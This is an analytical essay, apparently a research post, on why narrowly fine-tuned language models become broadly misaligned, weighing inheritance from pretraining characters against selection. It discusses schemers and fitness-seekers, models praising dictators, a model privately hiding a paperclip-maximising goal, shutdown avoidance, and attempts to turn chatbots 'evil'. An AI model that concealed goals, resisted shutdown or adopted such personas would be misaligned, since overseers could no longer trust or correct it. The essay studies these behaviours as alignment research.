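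The behavioral selection model allows for traits that selection cannot explain. All three kinds of motivation fit the training equally well, so which one a model ends up with must depend on something else, namely the implicit priors. One of these is simplicity. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, that it should pursue reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning is never used in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Another prior comes from what the network learned in pretraining. If a language model under selection praises dictators, this is compatible with the behavioral selection model, but the explanation comes from the prior.

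There is some evidence that the prior matters in emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of models as they read the evaluation questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From this activity they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. This worked for models that had only been pretrained as well as for chat models. The unevenness of the later misbehaviour across questions is therefore partly present before fine-tuning, as an explanation from pretraining requires. The result does not show that characters are the relevant part of what the models learned in pretraining.

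Selection would not normally add a useless trait to a cluster, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, 50 of which flatter the user. Ten replies praise a dictator, five of them flattering and five not. Raters who ignore politics approve 40 of the flattering replies and 10 of the others, and the developers train the model to write more replies like those 50. Flattery rises from 50% to 80%. If the raters approve replies that praise a dictator at the same rates as the rest, they approve four flattering ones and one other, so praise of dictators stays at 10%.

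Now suppose that all ten replies with praise were also flattering. Eight of them survive, and the share of replies with praise rises to 16%, although no rater wanted praise. Premise 3 therefore needs the condition that selection brings a useless trait into a cluster only if that trait is already connected with a useful one. Selection can then spread the useless trait, but it does not explain the connection. Possible sources of the connection include the people and characters in the training text and the way the network stores related concepts.

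The same calculation shows why an increase in a useless trait is more informative than its presence. A trait that selection doesn't act on should stay near its starting level. But models that learned to write insecure code went from almost never expressing admiration for Nazis to sometimes doing so. Selection on that trait alone would not have raised the rate, so something else must have.

### What a selected cluster should look like

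If usefulness produced a cluster, its traits should be present where they help and absent where they are a burden. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Once the animal has stopped moving, its brain is mostly a drain on energy. A pi-calculating agent would likewise cooperate with humans while doing so produced more decimals, and would stop at once if getting rid of the humans produced more.

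How closely a trait should match the situations where it is useful depends on the kind of motivation behind it. A schemer that understands its situation can adjust to circumstances it has never met, but a kludge of learned habits can't. A model that learned to flatter ordinary customers may therefore also flatter an auditor who has asked for blunt criticism. One such compliment wouldn't show that the flattery came from novels. To test for a useless trait, we should ask whether it was useful during training and whether a model still shows it when it can foresee that it will backfire.

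Praise of dictators does poorly on both counts. It would improve nothing in the bad examples that precede it, and it appears in answers to idle questions about dinner parties, where it brings the model no benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found higher rates under the Python-string format, but this does not favour either explanation. Although the format does not make praising dictators more useful, a reflex selected by training would also depend on a familiar context.

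A selected cluster should also be similar across different training texts. Two developers who pretrain on quite different texts but then reward the same behaviour should both end up with models that flatter. An inherited cluster should differ between the models if the characters in those texts combine their traits differently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It measured machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists group as the "dark triad", in chat models built on different mixtures of text, including one with added synthetic material about misaligned AI. Later training had removed most of the text's effect on these traits. Psychopathy still looked higher for two of the mixtures, but the results were inconclusive.

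Both selection for usefulness and the persona selection model predict such convergence. In the persona selection model, later training picks out the same mild-mannered Assistant from each network. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary which traits occur together in the training text and examine traits that later training does not affect. Praise of long-dead dictators might be suitable, provided that developers had not specifically trained against it.

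### Seven cases

Marks and colleagues attribute several kinds of model behaviour to characters in human writing. As examples of emotion, they cite Claude models expressing distress when users keep making harmful requests, and joy when the models finish a difficult piece of debugging. They know of no way Claude's later training would directly encourage these expressions. They also cite a Claude model running a vending-machine business that promised one customer a personal delivery and described its outfit as a navy blazer and a red tie. The table compares cases like these with traits that are more plainly useful.

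| Trait | Serves an apparent goal? | Raised reward? | Helps its companions? | Helped predict text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising dictators | No | Probably not | No: harmful advice works without it | Yes: extremists and villains |
| Open talk of domination | Power would, but announcing it rarely does | Probably not | No: harmful advice works without it | Yes: villains and fictional machines |
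| Distress at a failed task | No, and it can disrupt the task | Uncertain | No: admitting failure does not require it | Yes: frustrated people |
| Claiming to wear a blazer | No | Unlikely | A little: it supports other claims to be human | Yes: people describing themselves |
| Naming paperclips as a secret goal | Does not apply: it is the goal | Very unlikely | No: secrecy would suit any hidden goal | Yes: stories of AI takeover |
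| Flattery | Yes, if the goal is approval | Often | Yes: it makes bad advice more welcome | Yes: flatterers |
| Avoiding shutdown | Yes, for most goals | Only if a task depended on it | Yes: it leaves time to gather resources | Yes: people and fictional machines |

Every trait in the table helped to predict some text, because people have written about nearly everything a language model might say. The last column therefore shows only that text could have supplied each trait, and we can't use it to tell inherited traits from selected ones. The argument requires text that combines the traits in the cluster. Flattery and avoiding shutdown are both useful and common in writing, so neither is much evidence of where a cluster came from.

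Distress is less clear-cut than Marks and colleagues suggest. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In the longest version, which had eight turns, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B were rated at least 5, compared with below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

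To find out which stage of training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues gave the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the openings of replies and scored the continuations for frustration. The three pretrained models expressed frustration at broadly similar rates. When the opening was neutral, 6% of continuations from the chat version of Gemma expressed high frustration, compared with 2% for pretrained Gemma and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Later training had evidently increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

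So the tendency was there before any of these models became an assistant, which fits an origin in text, but later training may still have affected how often it appears. Google's training may have rewarded something close to distress, such as profuse apology, or it may have shaped an Assistant with an anxious character. Soligo and colleagues' comparison does not show which.

Their remedy directly tests whether the distress was useful. They trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to prefer the calm reply in each pair over the frustrated one. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. If distress had been helping Gemma solve problems, removing it should have lowered its scores. Researchers could similarly train a misaligned model to stop praising dictators and check whether its harmful advice becomes less frequent or less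 effective. A fall in frequency alone would be ambiguous, because the training might have weakened the whole character.

The blazer is a simpler case, because a system with no body can only disappoint a customer by promising to deliver goods in person. Marks and colleagues attribute the promise to the many humans among the characters that the network draws on, but they do not argue separately that training would not have rewarded it. Raters may enjoy a human manner, and the blazer could be an exaggerated form of a friendliness that did earn reward. Even so, the raters would have rewarded friendliness in general, while the jacket and the red tie are details of how people present themselves.

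Making paperclips is the model's final goal, and a final goal does not have to be useful for anything else. The argument here therefore depends on whether reward produced the goal, which Marks and colleagues all but rule out. They add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible. In the rest of its private thought, Claude planned to keep the conversation on the user's needs and not to mention paperclips. This secrecy would help a system with almost any unwelcome goal, so the example combines a goal that looks inherited with a strategy that either explanation would predict.

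The best evidence that reward plays no role in praise of dictators comes from a case without fine-tuning. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) includes a reply from a model whose prompt contained numbers that neo-Nazis use as symbols. Asked to choose dinner party guests, the model listed Hitler, Himmler, Goebbels and other fascists, then pointed out what the numbers meant and refused to continue. The numbers changed only the context, so the network must already have associated the symbols with these guests. But the numbers are much more directly connected to Nazis than insecure code is, so the example does little to explain how code could have the same effect.

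### Whether praise of tyrants could express a wish for power

A model that praises dictators might do so because it seeks the kind of power they had. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the praise could be a sign of a very useful trait. The model might also give harmful advice and show contempt for users, because a power-seeking system has little reason to treat them well. On this view, praising dictators is not useless, and the second premise is false.

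The usual reply is that announcing a desire for power would expose a scheming model, which first has to pass its developers' inspections. If the desire were useful, the model should act to obtain power without mentioning that it wants it.

This reply assumes a model that can foresee how people will react. A less capable model might want power and say so. The reply is also weaker against a fitness-seeker that cares only about its score on the current task, since later discovery would not change that score. But such a model would not benefit from the praise either.

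Revealing a ruthless goal can also be useful. Bostrom points out that when others can perceive an agent's goals, the agent may benefit from adopting goals that make the right impression on them. Omohundro, who credits Carl Shulman with the point, gives the example of an agent that makes itself value revenge and tells its opponents, so that they leave it alone. Human strongmen cultivate a reputation for cruelty for similar reasons. But this benefit doesn't apply in a conversation about dinner guests, where the model has no rivals to frighten or followers to recruit.

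In the self-descriptions that Weckauff and colleagues collected, some models admitted to being misaligned, and the rest claimed to be aligned while openly giving harmful answers. Neither behavior looks like careful scheming. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the admissions express the persona in another setting and do not necessarily describe the model's internal states accurately. Likewise, a model that announces a wish to rule the world may only be saying what suits the character.

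Even a wish for power would not explain the admiration. It would give a model reason to study how Stalin gained control of his party, but not to enjoy his company. Omohundro's chess robot would gain nothing from admiring a dead dictator. In people, the wish to dominate and admiration for those who succeeded often go together, and a network that learned from their writing could have picked up that connection. The objection does weaken open talk of domination as a clue, because the underlying wish would be useful, but it weakens praise of dictators who died decades ago much less.

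An experiment could separate the two readings. If the praise comes from a desire for power that also guides what models do, models that praise dictators more should also take more control when a task gives them the tools and opportunity. They should also praise dictators less when they have reason to think their developers are watching. If the praise is inherited from a character in text, it should depend more on what sort of person the conversation suggests is speaking.

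## How a model could inherit a cluster of traits from characters in text

The fourth premise of the argument is that people and characters in the training text combine these traits. Thrillers and political forums, for example, contain people who admire tyrants and would be happy to see a stranger harmed. But the argument also requires that the network learned the combination from such people in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes the Assistant more like them.

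### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues describe the persona selection model in terms of probability. In pretraining, the network learns a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example is evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that better predicted the Assistant's answer.

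This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The new weight of a character is proportional to its old weight times the probability that this character would have given the training answer. In symbols:

w_new(c) = w_old(c) · P(answer | c) / Σ_k w_old(k) · P(answer | k)

Here w(c) is the weight of character c, and P(answer | c) is the probability that c would give that answer to that prompt. The sum runs over all characters k, and dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1.

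Each weight applies to a whole character, so if training moves weight from characters who never praise a tyrant to characters who sometimes do, the model will praise tyrants more often.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of the system's behaviour this explains, and they accept that later training can teach skills that no character in the pretraining text had, such as the exact syntax for operating a software tool. In their account, training produces a distribution over characters rather than one coherent Assistant who behaves the same everywhere, and the conversation can shift that distribution further. For example, a prompt with many exchanges in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant obeys them. The network may also drop the character or portray it badly, as a novelist who knows no chemistry will write an unconvincing chemist. These concessions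 make the hypothesis more realistic but harder to refute.

### A careful helper, a careless coder and a saboteur

An example with invented numbers shows how the updating works. Suppose the Assistant could be a careful helper (weight 0.9), a careless coder (0.099) or a saboteur (0.001), and developers fine-tune the model on flawed code. The careful helper would write each flawed answer with probability 0.01, the careless coder with probability 0.2 and the saboteur with probability 0.6.

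| Flawed answers in training | Careful helper | Careless coder | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 78.5% | 21.4% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The odds that the answers come from a saboteur rather than a careless coder start at 1 to 99. The saboteur is three times as likely to write each answer, so the odds triple with each one. After one answer they are 3 to 99, and carelessness is still by far the best explanation. After five answers they are 243 to 99 in favor of the saboteur.

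Suppose the saboteur would praise a dictator in 20% of conversations that mention one, and the other two never would. The rate of praise is 0.02% before training, 0.4% after one flawed answer and almost 20% after ten, even though all ten answers are about code.

If the careless coder would instead write each flawed answer with probability 0.6, as the saboteur would, the odds of saboteur to careless coder stay at 1 to 99. The saboteur's weight still rises to about 1%, because the careful helper's weight falls to almost zero, but more examples don't raise it further. The probability of praising dictators levels off at about 0.2%.

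### The base-rate objection

A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result equally well. If models trained on insecure code had remained well behaved, a defender could have said that secure code is hard to write, that most people who get it wrong are untrained and not malicious, and that the models had therefore settled on a decent but unskilled character. The commenter accepted that insecure code is more likely than other code to come from a malicious author, but argued that poor engineers vastly outnumber capable saboteurs, so the author of a piece of insecure code is still probably harmless. On this reasoning, emergent misalignment is evidence against the persona selection model. The commenter added that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations of known results.

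Marks replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. In another example, which he picked at random, the code passes data from outside users to a Python function whose documentation warns prominently against doing so. In every example, the Assistant fills in only a few lines of a template, and those lines contain a security hole. The reader was not convinced, because beginners do leave their databases open to attack, and people do give everyone access to a file to make error messages go away.

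Marks also argued that it does not matter that malice is rare, because researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The persona selection model predicts that malicious behaviour will become more common, which it does in these models while remaining quite rare.

In the example, they disagree about whether the careless coder's probability is closer to 0.2 or 0.6. The base rate the reader relied on decides the outcome after one answer, but hardly matters after ten unless the two characters would write the same code. If they would, the reader is right that the saboteur stays improbable. Marks's second argument holds in both cases, because the saboteur's weight rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, even if the code would be the same. So we cannot tell from a small rise in malice who is right about the code, though a large rise would favour Marks if the persona selection model is true.

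Researchers could make the kind of advance prediction that the reader asked for by estimating the disputed probabilities before any fine-tuning. They could give a pretrained model a description of a careless programmer, then one of a saboteur, and record the probability it assigns to each flawed answer in each case. If the probabilities hardly differed, the persona selection model would predict little misalignment from fine-tuning on that data set.

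An accusation of hindsight is harder to answer when everyone already knows the results. Marks says that he and many others doubted explanations based on personas until they saw emergent misalignment, so he did not start with the theory and look for evidence to fit it. The reader thought the opposite result would have persuaded them just as easily.

Another experiment that Marks cites is less open to this charge. Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, such as by saying that the United States has 38 states. A defender could explain the opposite result only by supposing that a large group of living people use such names for fun, which the reader conceded would be a stretch. An author from the period is much more likely to use the old names than a modern one, so the examples strongly favour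 a character from that period. The belief about the states is also a useless companion trait in the argument's sense, since it does not help a model name birds, and it is hard to doubt that it came from old books.

### Why real models do not update exactly

In the example, ten answers were enough to settle on the saboteur. Narrow fine-tuning usually involves thousands, so exact updating should leave almost all the weight on one character. Real models behave less uniformly. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples each of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Depending on the model and the subject, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to the standard open-ended questions were misaligned.

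Suppose such a model started with odds of 1 to 99 on a saboteur against a careless adviser, and ended with a quarter of its weight on the saboteur and the rest on the careless adviser. Over 5,400 examples, the saboteur could have been only about 0.06% more likely than the careless adviser to write each one. It would be a strange coincidence if the two were so close to equally likely in all twelve combinations of model and subject.

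One way to save the hypothesis is to count each example as less than a full observation, since fine-tuning changes the network in small steps and soon stops. If each example counted as a thousandth of an observation, 5,400 of them would count as about five, and the saboteur in the earlier example would end with a weight of nearly 80%. But someone has to choose that fraction, and a hypothesis that can be adjusted to fit any rate of misbehaviour predicts less.

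A single character that misbehaves only some of the time, as most villains do, could also explain an intermediate rate without a mixture of characters. It would not explain the inverted personas that Weckauff and colleagues found, in which models gave harmful answers but identified with the description of an aligned system. In a preliminary analysis of their models' internal activity, they found one direction that tracks harmful behaviour and another that tracks the model's assessment of itself. The two were nearly at right angles in every model, so training could change one without changing the other. They suggest that insecure code and bad legal or security advice strengthened the traits behind harmful answers but had little effect on those behind the self-description. If so, the training changed a character rather than just selecting one from the text.

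Bayes' rule changes the weights of the characters but not the characters themselves. Costa and Vicente propose that narrow fine-tuning also damages the network's ability to portray characters and keep them distinct. They call this damage persona-model collapse. Their insecure-code models gave extreme and unstable ratings while playing roles, which fits the proposal. If the proposal is right, a useless trait may come from this damage rather than from any character in the text.

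### The toxic persona and other features

If fine-tuning shifts the Assistant towards characters from pretraining, the network's internal activity should contain traces of them. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity of the first into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, because they expected the model to have formed the important distinctions during pretraining.

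Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature to the network's activity while it wrote. They selected ten features. Adding any of these to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

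Wang and colleagues call the most effective of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to prompts in which users ask the model to play someone who ignores its rules. When they added the feature to GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character. The change in the feature's activity also separated the misaligned models they examined from the well-behaved ones without error.

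Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in fiction. The fiction feature was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, and these models gave more absurd or satirical answers. A feature for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. Both results fit the updating account, since someone who is joking is more likely to write a ridiculous answer than someone who is trying to swindle the reader.

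The variety of characters makes it harder to say which one a misaligned model has inherited. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. A misaligned model's cluster of traits may therefore be a blend of several characters. Some of them would praise a dictator sincerely and others as a joke, and a grader who reads one reply may not be able to tell which.

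The saboteur example can be extended to training data that mixes flawed and correct answers. Suppose that each character writes a correct answer whenever it does not write a flawed one. A saboteur would then write a correct answer with probability 0.4 and a careless coder with probability 0.8, so each correct answer is evidence against the saboteur. The data favor the saboteur only if more than about 39% of the answers are flawed. Wang and colleagues also found a threshold when they varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong for health advice and 75% for code.

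The toxic persona feature became substantially more active below this threshold, when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. At that share, exact updating in the example would leave nearly all the weight on the careful helper. The network seems to move towards the villain even when the data as a whole fit another character better.

The method of fine-tuning also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, with full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, on Qwen2.5 models. With low-rank adaptation, training on insecure code moved the model's activity towards a misalignment-persona direction in all five runs, and training on secure code barely moved it. With full fine-tuning, the activity of models that began as chat models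 moved slightly away from that direction, whether the code was secure or not. The updating account does not predict this difference, because the same examples should favour the same character whichever weights training can change.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some evidence that personas are still involved in full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing persona directions reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, and a random control had no such effect. The paper also discusses an experiment in which researchers pushed a smaller model's activity away from the persona direction during training. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, possibly because training overcompensated for the push. Each condition had only one run, so this result needs repeating.

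### Directions that form early in pretraining

The toxic persona feature shows that a misaligned chat model and a villain's speech produce similar activity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 saved stages of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, to find out when such representations form.

They gave the model at each stage a description of a character called Alex, who intends harm in one version and is harmless in the other, and had it continue a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model checked that the continuations were coherent and fitted the description. They took the difference in the network's average activity between the two sets of continuations as a direction for "evil", and could use it to steer a model towards more malicious answers. They found directions for sycophancy,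 rudeness and humour in the same way.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and perhaps earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest directions steered the finished chat model even though their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A second open model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results.

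So a direction for evil exists long before any developer rewards or corrects the Assistant, and later training starts with a model that already has it. Selection for usefulness therefore probably did not create the representation of a malicious character. But the researchers chose which traits to include in the character. Their evil persona harms and manipulates people through deception and cruelty, so finding one direction for the whole description does not show that the network had already linked those traits.

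The same method could test whether a model links two traits. Researchers could describe Alex only as someone who gives reckless advice, derive a direction from that description, and add it to a pretrained model that is writing about politics. If the characters then praised tyrants more often, the model must have connected the two traits before any training with rewards.

### Tracing features back to documents

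Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text underlies the features that cause misalignment. They first repeated the steering experiments in four open models. The most powerful feature, found in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Adding it to a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after narrow fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

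Two of their other features are closer to praise of dictators. The most effective feature in Llama 3.1 8B is labeled "Propagandistic Praise", and adding it made about 25% of the model's answers misaligned. The other, in Gemma 2 9B, produces declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". If a feature for propaganda also makes financial advice more harmful, the network has connected the two traits. But the 25% covers all eight test questions, and some of the misaligned answers may be the propaganda itself.

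The researchers then took a million web pages, split equally among 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The makers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so these pages substitute for it. The highest-ranked pages included fan-site profiles of fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. Other features responded to irony and mockery on almost any subject. Many of the pages were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral questions.

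This supports a loose form of the fourth premise, because the text connected with misalignment contains cruelty, contempt and a desire for power. It does not show how often the same author or character both admires tyrants and gives harmful advice. Finding that out would require reading the pages for that combination. A page that activates a feature may also have played no part in how the network learned it.

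Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such pages can make a model misaligned. For three of the features, they filtered the 50,000 highest-ranked pages and had a language model write a user request for each remaining page to answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs of request and page. In one version, GPT-4o mini tidied the page but preserved its content and tone, so the Assistant's reply was still essentially human writing. In another, GPT-4o mini used the page only as inspiration for a new request and reply.

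The human-written pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Across three models, two dataset sizes and two learning rates, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. Fine-tuning on the untidied pages worked even less well, and the models often produced text that looked like a web page instead of a reply. The synthetic pairs made up to 10.8% of answers misaligned, with only 5% incoherent. They also worked when the researchers took the pages from one model's feature and trained the other model on the result.

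The content of the pages also mattered, so the synthetic format was not the whole cause. When Vetter and colleagues made pairs in the same way from random pages, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the villainous pages. For Gemma 2, the figures were 3.8% and 6.3%. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the villainous pages. The villainous content had this effect only in combination with something that the human-written version lacked.

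This is a serious problem for the simplest account of inheritance, in which a model becomes villainous by learning from villains' words. The persona selection model offers a possible explanation. A story about a tyrant is poor evidence that its author is one, and a helpful assistant would also write such a story if a user asked for it. Each page came with a request that it fitted, so the careful helper would be almost as likely as the saboteur to write the examples, and training on them would take little weight away from the helper. A reply that gives a user harmful advice is much stronger evidence about the character of whoever wrote it. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the role of the assistant, and that synthetic pairs are an efficient way to specify that persona.

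However, this explanation came after the result, so the hindsight objection applies to it as well, and there are at least two other possible explanations. Chat models may learn badly from text that is not in the form of a reply, as the incoherent answers suggest. The phrasing of machine-written text may also cause part of the effect. Vetter and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, every data set that has produced emergent misalignment through supervised fine-tuning is synthetic. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, too, ordinary human-written data led to broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. To help settle the question, human experts could write a few thousand harmful replies to users' questions. If these caused misalignment and the web pages still did not, the role of the speaker would probably explain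 the difference.

The character may also be a rule-breaking chatbot rather than a literary villain. The strongest Gemma feature and the toxic persona feature both respond to attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, and many posts online discuss such attempts. A model that inherited its traits from the chatbots in those posts would still have inherited them from text. But to test the fourth premise, researchers would then have to check whether the chatbots in those posts, rather than villains in novels, praise dictators.

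### Changing the pretraining text

The traces described so far are mostly correlations between features and text. Researchers can test the text's influence directly by changing the pretraining data and observing the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* describes four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model situations with two possible actions, such as designing its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. They had written synthetic documents to match some of these situations but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

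| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of aligned AI had a large effect, which extended to questions they did not cover and persisted after chat training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the chat-trained model that had been trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So the characters in pretraining text can influence the Assistant.

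The evidence about clusters of bad traits is weaker. Training on the stories of misaligned AI had only a small effect on answers to the questions the stories matched, and none on answers to the others. After chat training, the model trained on these stories chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The misaligned actions on the test, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, are useful for many goals, so the results provide little evidence about useless traits.

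The researchers also tried to use stories of aligned AI to protect models against emergent misalignment, and failed. Based on the updating example, we would expect this failure even if models inherit traits from characters. Each flawed answer triples the odds of the saboteur, so if better stories made the saboteur a hundred times less probable at the start, about four more flawed answers would restore the odds. Training on thousands of examples would overwhelm any such change. The failure is equally compatible with the view that characters in stories have nothing to do with emergent misalignment, so it isn't evidence for or against inheritance.

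Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, wrote the desired character into the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution, a numbered set of principles, and had a language model add short first-person comments based on it to about 10% of the documents. A special marker for the assistant preceded each comment. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then fine-tuned all of them on the same conversations, in which the Assistant expressed the constitution's values.

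The model that had read the comments from the start followed the constitution better than the standard model and chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. A model that received the comments only near the end of pretraining showed no such improvement on the dilemmas. The gain also appeared only when the later conversations were written in the manner of the character from pretraining, which the researchers call persona binding.

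One of their tests resembles a model inheriting a useless trait along with others. The character in the comments often cites articles of the constitution, and so does the Assistant in the fine-tuning conversations. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every conversation that cited it and fine-tuned the models on the rest. The standard model never cited the missing article. The model pretrained on text with the character still cited it in four of the five cases, and on average 21% as often as after the full fine-tuning. This habit must have come from the character in the pretraining text, because the remaining conversations didn't teach the model to cite that article.

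The experiment is therefore an example of a cluster of traits inherited from text, but an artificial one. The character had a consistent voice, its own marker and tens of millions of appearances, whereas admirers of tyrants are scattered across the web and share no label. When the comments were in the third person, smaller models followed the constitution only about as closely as the standard model did. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues failed to cause misalignment with pages about villains. In both cases, the Assistant picked up a character's traits much more easily from text in the Assistant's own voice.

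Minder and colleagues conclude that later training determines which persona the Assistant becomes but cannot install values that pretraining did not teach. Their experiments do not support a claim this general, because the later training was supervised fine-tuning on about 300,000 conversations, with no reinforcement learning, and the largest model was far smaller than those companies deploy. They say it is an open problem whether the connection between the Assistant and its pretrained character would survive reinforcement learning.

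## Why shared useless traits are evidence of a common source

Minder and colleagues knew the source of their model's habit of citing a missing article because they had written that habit into the pretraining text. Nobody has such a record for praise of dictators, so researchers must infer its source from the traits and the circumstances in which they appear. Biologists inferred the ancestry of species in much the same way long before they could read genes, and they learned to rely on features that did little for the animal.

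### Darwin's rule

In the chapter on classification in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that the features that matter most to an animal's way of life are poor guides to classifying it. Whales and fishes have similar outlines and fins, but both need them for swimming, so two unrelated lines of animals could each have evolved them. Darwin called such adaptive features "almost valueless to the systematist", meaning a naturalist who classifies species. He thought better guides were trivial details, such as how an insect folds its wings, and rudimentary organs, such as certain teeth in the upper jaws of young ruminants.

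The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) gives two clearer examples in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin*. Sharks and dolphins share a torpedo shape, which natural selection would probably produce in any large ocean predator. Humans and monkeys share a tailbone, which is useless in humans, so a common ancestor explains why humans have one and selection does not.

Darwin thought a single trifling feature could mislead, but that if several occur together in many species with different habits, we can feel "almost sure" that the species inherited them. He also noted that naturalists particularly value features that always occur together for no apparent reason. In 1872 he changed "certain characters" in this remark to "several trifling characters", according to Darwin Online's comparison of editions. Praising dictators and giving harmful advice are a similar combination in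 language models, except that only the praise is useless.

Darwin's discussion of whales also shows how useless features can be evidence about useful ones. Body shape is poor evidence that whales are related to fishes. But whales resemble one another in so many ways, large and small, that Darwin did not doubt they had also inherited their shape from a common ancestor. In the argument about language models, the source of the praise is likewise used as evidence for the source of the harmful advice.

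### Copying errors in manuscripts

Editors of ancient texts reason similarly about manuscripts. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and made mistakes. Suppose two manuscripts of a history agree that a battle took place in spring. If the author wrote that, the agreement shows only that both manuscripts descend from the author's original. But suppose both also leave out the same half-sentence and misspell a general's name in the same odd way. Two scribes are unlikely to have made both mistakes independently, so one probably copied the other's manuscript, or both copied a lost one that already contained the mistakes.

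Some shared mistakes are weak evidence. When a word occurs twice on a page, a scribe can skip from the first occurrence to the second and leave out everything between them, and two scribes can easily do this in the same place. The omission is as useless as the misspelt name, but it is much more likely to happen twice independently. So the strength of the evidence depends on how improbable the shared feature would be without a common source. Uselessness matters because it rules out one explanation for a feature arising twice, which is that it was useful both times.

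A scribe could also switch to a different source halfway through a book. Shared mistakes in the first half would then not be evidence of where the second half came from. An animal gets its whole body from the same parents, which is why Darwin could use a whale's minor features to draw conclusions about its shape. A language model could be more like the manuscript with two sources, learning to give harmful advice from fine-tuning examples and to praise tyrants from old forum threads.

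### Likelihood ratios

Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, state Darwin's rule mathematically. They start from the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if O is more probable under H₁. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so:

likelihood ratio = P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂)

Here P(O | H₁) is the probability of the observation if H₁ is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither hypothesis.

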